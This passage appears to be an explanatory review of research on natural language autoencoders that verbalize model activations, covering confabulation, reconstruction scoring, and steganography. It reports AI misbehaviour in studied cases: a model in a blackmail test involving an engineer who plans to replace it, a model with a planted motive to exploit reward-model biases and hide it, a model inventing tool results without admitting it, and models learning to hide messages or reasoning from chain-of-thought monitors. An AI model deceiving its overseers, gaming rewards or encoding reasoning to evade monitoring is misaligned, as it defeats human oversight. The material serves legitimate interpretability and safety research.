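A KL penalty helps keep the verbalizer close to the language it learned in the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. With a warm start, the text stayed readable, and paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the FVE only slightly. But the warm start also affects the descriptions' style. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, observes that their explanatory style partly reflects how Claude imagines a model's internal processing.

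Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* independently developed a similar system for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Its warm start used Pan and colleagues' questions and word prediction instead of summaries. The descriptions were mostly guesses about the surrounding text, and often wrong in detail. For a problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description was of Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also warns that the verbalizer could do its own reasoning. Given an activation from the middle of a calculation, it might guess the problem, solve it and report a result that the target model had not reached.

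### Activations that no text produced

One way to rule out guesses about the input is to describe a vector that no input produced. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. They added and subtracted activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". If the descriptions follow the arithmetic, the description of this result should mention "queen".

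The expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of descriptions, depending on the model, while the subtracted word almost never appeared. Even when the description of the third word alone ("woman" in this example) never mentioned the expected word, the combined vector produced it 77% to 82% of the time, so the verbalizer was responding to the vector itself and not just to an added word that suggested the answer. But these are simple associations between words, and a plan or a belief may be harder to describe.

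### Editing the description

The reconstructor can turn an edited description into a change in the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, before the model had written the second, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then rebuilt an activation from each version of the description. They added the difference between the two, Δ, to the model's activation at that point:

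h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other endings were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Earlier research found by other methods that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes in advance, which makes it more credible that Opus 4.6 does too. The edit itself is weaker evidence of planning, because the new description contained the word "mouse" and the added vector may only have made that word more likely.

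A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token at the end of the formula, and added the resulting vector to the model's activation there. Although the edit included no instruction to write an odd number, the model gave odd numbers more often than when the researchers added a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

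This result suggests that the edit changed something the model used to choose its answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A random vector is also a weak comparison, because a vector for "penalty" taken from an unrelated text might have had the same effect.

Both experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. The edit could work even if the original description was a lucky guess, as long as the reconstructor can turn "even numbers are penalised" into a useful vector. In the second experiment, the verbalizer could also have based its description of the reward on traces of the formula in the activation, whether or not the model was using that information.

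### Tracing a strange behaviour to its cause

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user in distress mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language and rarely any other foreign language.

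The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is strong independent support for the descriptions, because they had led the researchers to a specific fault to look for. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour. The verbalizer may also have been making its own guess about the user's language. Anthropic usually builds its NLAs from early versions of its Claude models, so the verbalizer may have learned the same habit from the same data.

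In another case, the researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool returned its result, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's 92 did.

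Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers think the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive the user. The attribution graph confirms that the model had calculated the answer early but does not show whether deception was involved.

### Does the model recognise a test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them as tests. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, the model did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

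Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should affect that belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any token's description mentioned a test.

- Real use or test: According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the measure was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% on ordinary conversations. The model never wrote that it suspected a test in the destructive-coding transcripts.
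- Steering: The researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and those for a similar prompt that did not. Adding this difference raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- Realism: They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

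The first and third comparisons change the text the model reads. A verbalizer could produce similar results by guessing this text and recognising a benchmark for itself. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so it is better evidence that the descriptions depend on the model's activations. Adding the vector shows only that the verbalizer can report information about testing that researchers have added to the activations. The drop after subtracting it is more informative, because it suggests that the activations already contained such information.

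The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not show how often the model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the percentage was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

### Auditing a model with a planted motive

The researchers also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and to hide this. Another Claude model, acting as an auditor, then tried to find the motive behind the odd behaviour.

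Because the researchers had planted the motive, they could check the auditor's answer, which they cannot do with a model's belief about being tested. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. But the NLA did not help the auditor find many more of the individual biases. It also gave no advantage when the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, where a search for "reward model" found the fictional study almost immediately.

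The NLA's training data did not include the fictional study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could have recalled the study from its weights instead of finding it in the activation. Differences between layers are evidence that recall is not the full explanation. Explanations from an NLA trained near the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea. Earlier research had also found features for reward-model bias near the middle but not at later layers. Recall would still be useful to an auditor, but it would not show what the model was representing at that moment.

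A planted motive may also be easier to detect than the causes of ordinary behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) studied unexpected behaviour that models showed without special training, and found that NLA descriptions did not help another model predict which prompt changes would alter that behaviour.

### What a model recognises but cannot report

A model's activations may contain information that the model cannot give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests this with three attributes: a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. These can help a model predict the next word, but a chatbot rarely has to name them. The researchers removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer.

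Qwen3-8B answered a question about each attribute, worded in 32 different ways. It was given either the text or only NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight places in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. This makes it less likely that the descriptions only repeat what anyone could learn by giving the model the text and asking it.

The comparison does not show whether Qwen had already recognised the attribute. Qwen received eight descriptions of each activation, and its verbalizer had extra training in describing texts. The verbalizer might have inferred the period itself from clues in the activations, such as old-fashioned vocabulary. The test also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA would have less hidden knowledge to reveal.

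Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen office tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations at the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the activations marked the result as false. In transcripts without inventions, only about 1% of descriptions gave a similar signal. The researchers knew which results Qwen had invented, so they could confirm that these descriptions correctly flagged an invention. Confirming that Qwen itself represented the result as invented is harder, because the verbalizer could have noticed that the result looked fake.

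## Does accurate reconstruction show that a description is true?

Bazzani and Mossing knew which results Qwen had invented, but nobody has a record of what an activation represents. Reconstruction is the only test that every NLA description undergoes in training, and Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass it without being true.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Their example is a description that makes two claims: an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The claim about words identifies the activation, because it helps the reconstructor locate it among all possible activations. The claim about bad news characterises what the activation does. If the reconstructor can already rebuild the activation without the claim about bad news, deleting that claim leaves the score unchanged. Replacing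 it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, affects the score only as far as the new words change the rebuilt vector.

Changing the activation is a better test of what it does. In earlier research, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model represented Texas before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. A wrong account of the Texas feature would probably have predicted a different answer and failed this test.

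One objection is that editing descriptions has changed a model's behaviour, as when "mouse" replaced "rabbit" in the couplet experiment. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can affect the reconstruction, but reply that the score depends on where the words move the vector, not on whether they are true. The evidence for the description in that experiment was the change in the model's output.

This argument shows that a good score does not guarantee a true description, but it does not show whether false descriptions score well in practice. If a true description were the easiest way to identify an activation, accurate reconstruction would still be useful evidence that a description is true.

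### Starting an NLA on falsehoods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start, which uses descriptions written by Claude, introduces unknown biases. To test how much the warm start matters, Claude was asked to make every statement in these descriptions false in an experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï (2026) cites the result in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* as a sign that reconstruction does not select against false claims.

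For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages and that the workshop required silk, glue, scissors and plastic, but it correctly quoted the excerpt's last word, "wheat". The researchers trained one NLA from false descriptions like this one and another from ordinary descriptions. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge both NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts.

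| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text, after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text, after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions ended up reconstructing almost as well as the ordinary NLA, with an FVE only 0.02 lower, although 99.3% of its claims were still untrue. The ordinary NLA made about ten times as many true claims, but its share of true claims fell by almost two-thirds when it was trained for reconstruction.

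The judge compared the claims with the text, not with the activation. The researchers therefore call the claims "implausible" instead of false, since a claim that is wrong about the text could be right about what the model represented. Probably few of the implausible claims are right in that way. For example, given the same blog post about strength training, one NLA described a book on exercise design and the other described marketing for rehabilitation equipment.

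In two further experiments, training did remove content planted in the warm-start descriptions. In one, Claude ended every description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence every time, but dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. In the other, Claude wrote descriptions that expressed a love of Carthage, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Carthage appeared in 9% of the verbalizer's descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. By the end it appeared in two of 1,000, and one of those was about Carthage College.

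This is reassuring about one kind of bias, because an opinion Claude adds to every description is unlikely to survive. But the sentence probably disappeared because it was useless, not because it was false. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a remark repeated for every activation uses tokens without helping to identify any of them. The false claims about textiles and exercise varied with the text, so the reconstructor could learn to use them.

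### How can false text rebuild an activation?

One explanation is that reconstruction depends mostly on the few true parts of a description. NLA descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last token of the text, and Claude nearly always quoted that token correctly even when told to lie. *some observations about nla explanations*, a post about the open-model NLAs, reports that removing this last paragraph badly damaged the reconstruction, while removing both of the others made little difference. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

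Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to rebuild activations of Qwen3-8B from the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore earn much of its reward by quoting the end of the input, which would tell a reader nothing new. But the last paragraph may not always matter most. In a different setup, *nla thought anchors* found that the first sentence had the largest effect on reconstruction.

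Another explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If the verbalizer tends to describe exercise blogs as exercise books, the reconstructor can learn that "a book about exercise" stands for a blog. The text would then carry information about the activation but mislead a person who took it literally.

The experiment used a small model and only 20,000 documents. Better NLAs make true claims more often. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were true, as were 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA. FVE scores for different target models are not strictly comparable, but this is another sign that a higher FVE need not mean more accurate text.

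### Informative but mostly unsupported

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) separately measured the usefulness and accuracy of descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. To measure usefulness, they gave another language model only the description and asked it multiple-choice questions about the source text, such as its topic, language or tense. To measure accuracy, they also gave it the source text and had it check each claim in the description.

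The model answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly, but the text contradicted or didn't support 76% to 93% of the claims. These figures exclude predictions about what comes next and claims about the target model's hidden computation.

In one of their examples, the description is both useful and wrong. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description includes the phrase "his actual full name is Kristopher Ellis", then gives two other surnames. A reader could correctly conclude that the text reveals someone's real name, but would get the name wrong.

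The researchers then trained new NLAs for three open models to see how these properties changed during training. The descriptions became better at distinguishing a text from a very similar one, but also less reliable. The researchers combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index, which correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index and FVE both changed over the same training run, so these correlations do not prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

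Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce confabulation in Claude's NLAs, but the rate stayed roughly flat. The results may differ because the teams used different models or judged claims differently. Training from an ordinary warm start did not make the claims more accurate in any of these experiments.

Longer training can also make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed when a book was written and how a model might have solved a mathematics problem. Scores on both tests rose over the first 100 training steps and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that further training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

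### Information that reconstruction cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also show that some true information earns no reward even from a perfect reconstructor. NLA training rescales every activation h to length 1, and the reconstructor's estimate u has length 1 too. The squared error is therefore

‖h − u‖² = 1 + 1 − 2h · u

Suppose a description is compatible with several activations whose mean is μ. The average error is 2 − 2μ · u, which is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ. The lowest possible error is therefore

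2 − 2‖μ‖

Only the mean of the remaining possibilities matters for reconstruction. In the paper's example, an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The table adds two descriptions for comparison.

| Description | Remaining directions | Length of mean | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all four | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | right, left | 0 | 2 |
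| "Right or up" | right, up | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | right | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out half of the possibilities, so they contain the same amount of information. But "horizontal" scores no better than an empty description, because right and left cancel out in the mean. This training therefore gives a verbalizer no extra reward for reporting "horizontal", even when it is true and a reader would want to know it.

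### Rewarding the whole range of possibilities

Lek and colleagues propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. The reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise, and a description receives a higher reward if it makes this easier.

Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction turns it into (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, the probability is 51% for right and 44% for up. The best estimate lies between them, at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, which raises the probability of right to 96%. The best estimate is now (0.91, 0), and the squared error falls to 0.01.

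The full reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 to 8. Intermediate noise levels matter most, because with almost no noise the activation is obvious without a description, and with almost nothing but noise the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" increases the expected reward by about ln 2, or 0.69, which is the information gained by halving the possibilities.

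The researchers compared the two methods on three models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, ordinary NLA | 79.7% | 84.2% | 77.5% |
| Questions answered correctly, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | 83.7% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 60.8% | 72.8% |
| Writing defects per description, ordinary NLA | 1.63 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
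| Writing defects per description, Flow-NLA | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 9 to 17 points while keeping the descriptions about as informative, though most claims were still unsupported. This suggests that making descriptions more informative doesn't have to increase confabulation.

It is less clear why the method helps. The example shows why ordinary training ignores some true information, but not why it adds false details. The new reward does not check claims against the text either, and the researchers warn that it may still favour unsupported wording. They also changed other parts of the training, such as scoring descriptions with an average of recent reconstructors, so the improvement may not come from the new reward alone.

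### Changing one claim

Denamganaï tested Šekrst and Geld's argument more directly by changing a single claim in a description. The experiment used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and treated the reconstructor as an ideal reader. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of two competing descriptions, and the description whose reconstruction was closer to the true activation counted as the better one.

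When the competing descriptions came from other conversations, the original won all 320 comparisons. The descriptions therefore identified their activations very well. But when the competitor was a copy with one claim changed, the original won only 60.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, from 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to whether a claim had changed. Changing one claim in a description increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, measured as an angle between vectors. One such change replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in the claim that the user was asking about trademark compliance. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. Replacing the description with one from another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

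The experiment assumes that the original description is true, which is a serious weakness. Lek and colleagues found that the source text did not support 93% of the claims made by the released NLA for this model. Many of the altered copies may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case we would expect a result near 50%. The result is good evidence that small edits hardly affect reconstruction, but weaker evidence that the reconstructor cannot distinguish true claims from false ones.

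*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a similar edit to measure how much the reconstruction depends on a claim. It reverses the claim and records how far the reconstruction score drops. Even a large drop would not prove the claim true, because the reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false claim.

### Which claims deserve more trust?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat the reconstruction score as proof. They recommend reading descriptions for their themes and checking any important conclusion by other means. For example, their NLA correctly identified the subject of a text about Korean historical records but named a source that the text did not mention. The figures for Opus 4.6 support this advice, since claims about themes were true more than twice as often as claims about names or details. But more than a third of the thematic claims were still false or unsupported.

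They also give more weight to claims that recur. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more often true than claims that appeared once. Repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same verbalizer writes every description and may repeat its mistakes.

The strongest evidence that reconstruction favours truth comes from deleting claims from the description. On average, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim that was related to the text also did more harm than removing an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern fits a test of closeness better than a test of truth, since a related falsehood points to roughly the right activation. Even on that reading, the score contains some information about truth, but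 the effect was too noisy to settle whether any particular claim was true.

Training can reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing took fully trained NLAs and trained them for 50 more steps with an extra reward from a Claude judge. The judge compared each description with the source text and several possible continuations, and gave it a score s from 1 to 9. They added β(s − 5)/4 to the usual reward and chose β so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in the total reward.

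This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate without harming most other test results. The descriptions became slightly vaguer, going from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. When the researchers used the extra reward throughout training, vagueness became a serious problem. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA invented a club at Loyola University Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

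The judge could check only statements about the text. Statements about what the model was thinking neither gained nor lost reward, so the extra training gives no direct reason to trust them more. It could also mislead readers, who may see that a description is right about the text and assume that it is right about the model too.

The same limit applies to nearly all the evidence on confabulation. A reader can check an NLA's claims about the text against the text, but not its claims about a model's beliefs or plans, which are the main reason to use an NLA. Researchers could look in the training data for the cause of the switch into Russian, but a secret goal in a deployed model might leave no record there. Šekrst and Geld point out that even in the experiments on whether Claude recognised a test, what changed in its activations could be a representation of artificial-looking prompts rather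 than a belief that it was being tested.

They propose three rules for using NLA descriptions:

- Test a sample of the claims about what an activation does by changing the activation and observing the model.
- Report these claims separately from the words that identify the activation, and label untested ones as hypotheses.
- Publish the error rate for checkable claims, and assume that uncheckable claims are wrong at least as often.

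The assumption about error rates is cautious, but nobody has shown it is correct. A verbalizer might be better or worse at reporting a strong intention than a minor detail of the text.

One suggested test of a claim is to edit it and change the model's activation to match, as in the rhyming experiment. If the edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score doesn't support the claim. Checks would take less work this way, but a successful edit would not rule out that the original claim was a lucky guess.

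## Can readable text carry a hidden message?

An NLA that started from false descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary one, so its text held information that a person reading it literally would have missed. Text and meaning can come apart in several ways:

- Language drift is a gradual change in how a trained model uses words, with no concealment involved.
- Openly unreadable reasoning is working that the model uses but a person cannot follow, like private shorthand. The reader can at least see that there is a problem.
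- A hidden message is information the model already has, placed inside text that reads as ordinary.
- Hidden reasoning is a computation that the model carries out step by step inside text that appears to be about something else.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) explain in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that hidden messages and hidden reasoning, both forms of steganography, threaten monitoring in different ways. If a task is too long for a model to do without writing anything down, and the model's written reasoning contains no trace of that task, a monitor could conclude that the model is not doing it. Hidden reasoning would invalidate this argument, but a hidden message would not, because it contains only what the model has already worked out or received. Schulz and colleagues know of no case of hidden reasoning in a model in public use.

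### How two components could develop a private code

One image system learned to hide information without being rewarded for secrecy. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied two networks trained together. One turned aerial photographs into maps, and the other turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded maps that looked real and reconstructed photographs that matched the originals.

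The second network restored details that a map leaves out, such as the colour of a roof. A pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the rebuilt photograph, although the map showed plain grey there. The first network had stored the details in the map as variations too faint to see. Random noise of about 1% of the brightness range ruined the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a compressed JPEG file. The researchers could also add a faint signal to almost any map and make the second network produce whatever photograph they chose.

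The two rewards explain this result, because the map had to look like a map but also contain more information than a map can visibly show. The second network adapted too, by responding to increasingly faint signals as training went on. An NLA has a similar setup, with text in place of the map and a KL penalty to keep the text close to ordinary prose. Words cannot vary as finely as pixels, but a writer's choice of synonyms, order and facts can still carry information.

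Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, observed the same kind of adaptation in language. A speaker network described one of two pictures, and a listener network had to pick the right one. When the pair trained together without any English to learn from, the listener was right 98% of the time, while people who read the same messages did no better than chance.

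Systems that started from English drifted in three ways: some produced ungrammatical text, some changed the meaning of words, such as using "tree" for the ground, and in others the listener inferred more from a sentence than a person would. To isolate this last kind of drift, the researchers restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was fluent and true. They then trained more and more of the system.

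| What training could adjust | Trained listener correct | Human listener correct |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also how the speaker processes images | 92% | 90% |
| Also how the listener processes images | 96% | 88% |

In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the trained listener still picked the right one. The researchers suggest that the speaker and listener had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. The gap between the two listeners is modest, but checking the sentences for grammar or accuracy would not have revealed it.

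Keeping the listener fixed removes one half of this process. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli et al., 2025) trained a speaker to summarise passages for a frozen listener, which then answered questions about them. The speaker's style still depended on the reward. A penalty for length produced text without words such as "the" and "of", while a penalty for text to which the listener assigned low probability kept the grammar closer to normal.

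*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) reports that speakers also exploited overconfident listeners and developed conventions that other listeners did not share. Training with several listeners at once avoided this. Viteri and colleagues' finding that other models could use Llama's reasoning is reassuring because it suggests that the reasoning did not depend on such conventions.

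### The paraphrase test

Paraphrasing a text can test whether it carries a hidden message, because a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning. If the component that reads the text performs much worse on the paraphrase, this suggests that the original wording carried information beyond its meaning. The test can give a false positive if the paraphrase drops a detail or changes a quoted word.

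Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such changes on descriptions from their Claude NLAs. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The French result is the most informative because translation replaces nearly every word, which would destroy a code that depended on English spelling or on the choice between English synonyms.

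Two other changes lowered FVE substantially, and their effect may have grown late in training. One condensed each description to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers do not count either result as evidence of a code, because both changes remove information. That explanation is convincing for the summaries but less so for the coherent rewrites. Two contradictory claims cannot both be true, so if the reconstructor does worse without them, it was not relying on their literal truth. The claims may have expressed uncertainty between two possibilities, which would be harmless, but a reader would have to know to interpret them that way.

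Some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text, which shows that an NLA's reconstructions can improve while its text becomes unreadable. Even with a warm start, writing quality declined steadily during training. The researchers expect that enough further training would eventually lead to steganography, though they have not seen this happen.

The test cannot detect a code built from meanings. The listener that picked the right picture from "Mike has a hat" might pick it from a paraphrase too. An NLA that consistently describes exercise blogs as exercise books could also pass, because a rewording would keep the false claim. Zhou and May (*Conceptual Steganography*, 2026) confirmed in four open models that information carried by the content of reasoning survives paraphrasing better than information carried by particular words. The NLA results are therefore good evidence against a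 code in the wording, but they leave open whether the descriptions mean what they appear to mean.

### Penalising words in the reasoning

Developers might train a model not to write suspicious things in its chain of thought. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested what effect such training could have. They gave small models tasks that required them to write out their reasoning, rewarded correct answers, and penalised certain words that the reasoning would normally contain.

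In successful runs, the models replaced the penalised words with others and still solved the tasks. Some substitutes were close in meaning to the originals, while others had no obvious connection to them. In a task about what different characters believe, a model also replaced names it had not seen during training, so it had learned a general habit of substitution rather than just a fixed list.

The researchers also tested whether the model relied on the substitutes. On one task, they began the model's reasoning with a fixed substitute that was often wrong for the problem. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the same opening without a substitute had no effect. So the penalty had changed the vocabulary of the reasoning but not the method, and a developer who looked only for the original words would have believed the reasoning was gone.

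The experiment is weaker evidence that models can hide reasoning from an attentive reader. The monitor searched only for listed words, and a person reading the working could probably have guessed what many of the substitutes meant. Skaf and colleagues call the result steganographic because their monitor missed it, but Schulz and colleagues classify it as openly encoded reasoning because the text was not disguised as something else.

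### Hiding a message and hiding a computation

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) measured the two abilities separately. In the message test, 34 models had to answer an ordinary question while hiding a given sequence of numbers in the answer. Many could barely do this. On the shortest sequences, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, hid 92% of the numbers correctly and the whole sequence 54% of the time. No model hid a complete sequence of 16 digits or more. Newer Claude models generally did better than older ones.

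Karpov tested only five models for hidden computation, using problems that each model could usually solve with visible reasoning but not without it. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered correctly without a monitor noticing, and failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote meaningless filler first. The success rate was zero for most combinations of model and problem type, and at most 11% for any of them.

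Every model did at least as well with filler as with hidden reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with filler that it did not solve with hidden reasoning, and it solved none with hidden reasoning that it did not also solve with filler. However, some of the failures with hidden reasoning were refusals, and in others the model ignored the instruction and reasoned openly. Karpov also used only prompting, which may not bring out everything a model could learn to do.

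Schulz and colleagues therefore also tried training. They compared unreadable reasoning, hidden messages and hidden reasoning, using instructions with examples, reinforcement learning and supervised training on correct demonstrations. The table summarises the reinforcement learning and supervised training results on ordinary cover tasks. For hidden reasoning, the supervised results cover 11 combinations of model and task.

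| | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Openly unreadable reasoning | Near-perfect almost at once | Learned within 200 steps |
| Hidden message | Near-perfect after about 100 steps | Learned in 300 to 2,100 steps |
| Hidden reasoning | 69% of steps correct after 760 training steps (chance is 50%) | Learned in 900 to 10,200 steps in six cases, not learned in five |

When a model learned hidden reasoning under supervised training, it needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as it needed for hidden messages. In the failures, the first few hidden values were right and the rest were close to chance. This suggests that the model worked out the first few silently and then hid them, instead of reading each value back and using it for the next one, as hidden reasoning requires.

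The researchers suggest that hidden reasoning requires a model to do too much at once. At each step, it has to recover its last hidden result, update it, hide the new one and continue writing sensible text on another subject. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the one exception they found. On a cover task whose visible answer consisted mostly of arbitrary choices, models learned hidden reasoning under all three methods. With instructions and examples alone, GPT-5.5 reached 92% accuracy on the hidden problem, compared with 46% without any reasoning, though none of the other eight models succeeded. A large open model also learned to use the hidden channel when training rewarded only its final answer.

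When the researchers changed one hidden value in the successful cases, most models carried the error forward, which suggests they were using the hidden text. This makes the exception credible. The exception matters in practice because AI agents also make many arbitrary choices in their work, such as what to name the variables in a program.

The results are still reassuring overall about the models tested. The researchers explicitly asked for the behaviour and used hidden problems much simpler than a real plan to deceive, so ordinary training should be less likely to produce it. But they could apply reinforcement learning only to small and medium-sized models, and only the more capable model succeeded on the harder version. They tested the leading models in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. If their explanation is right, hidden reasoning should be easier for models that can do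 more computation per token.

Such a model would also have less need for it, because the model could do more of its reasoning without writing it out. According to 凤凰网科技, tests by Taylor and colleagues found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. However, the recent models had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

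### Drift after reinforcement learning

Language drift needs no instruction to hide anything. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, reported that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Penalising the mixture made the text more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine how far this can go. They define drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output:

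drift = E[KL(human text ‖ model text)]
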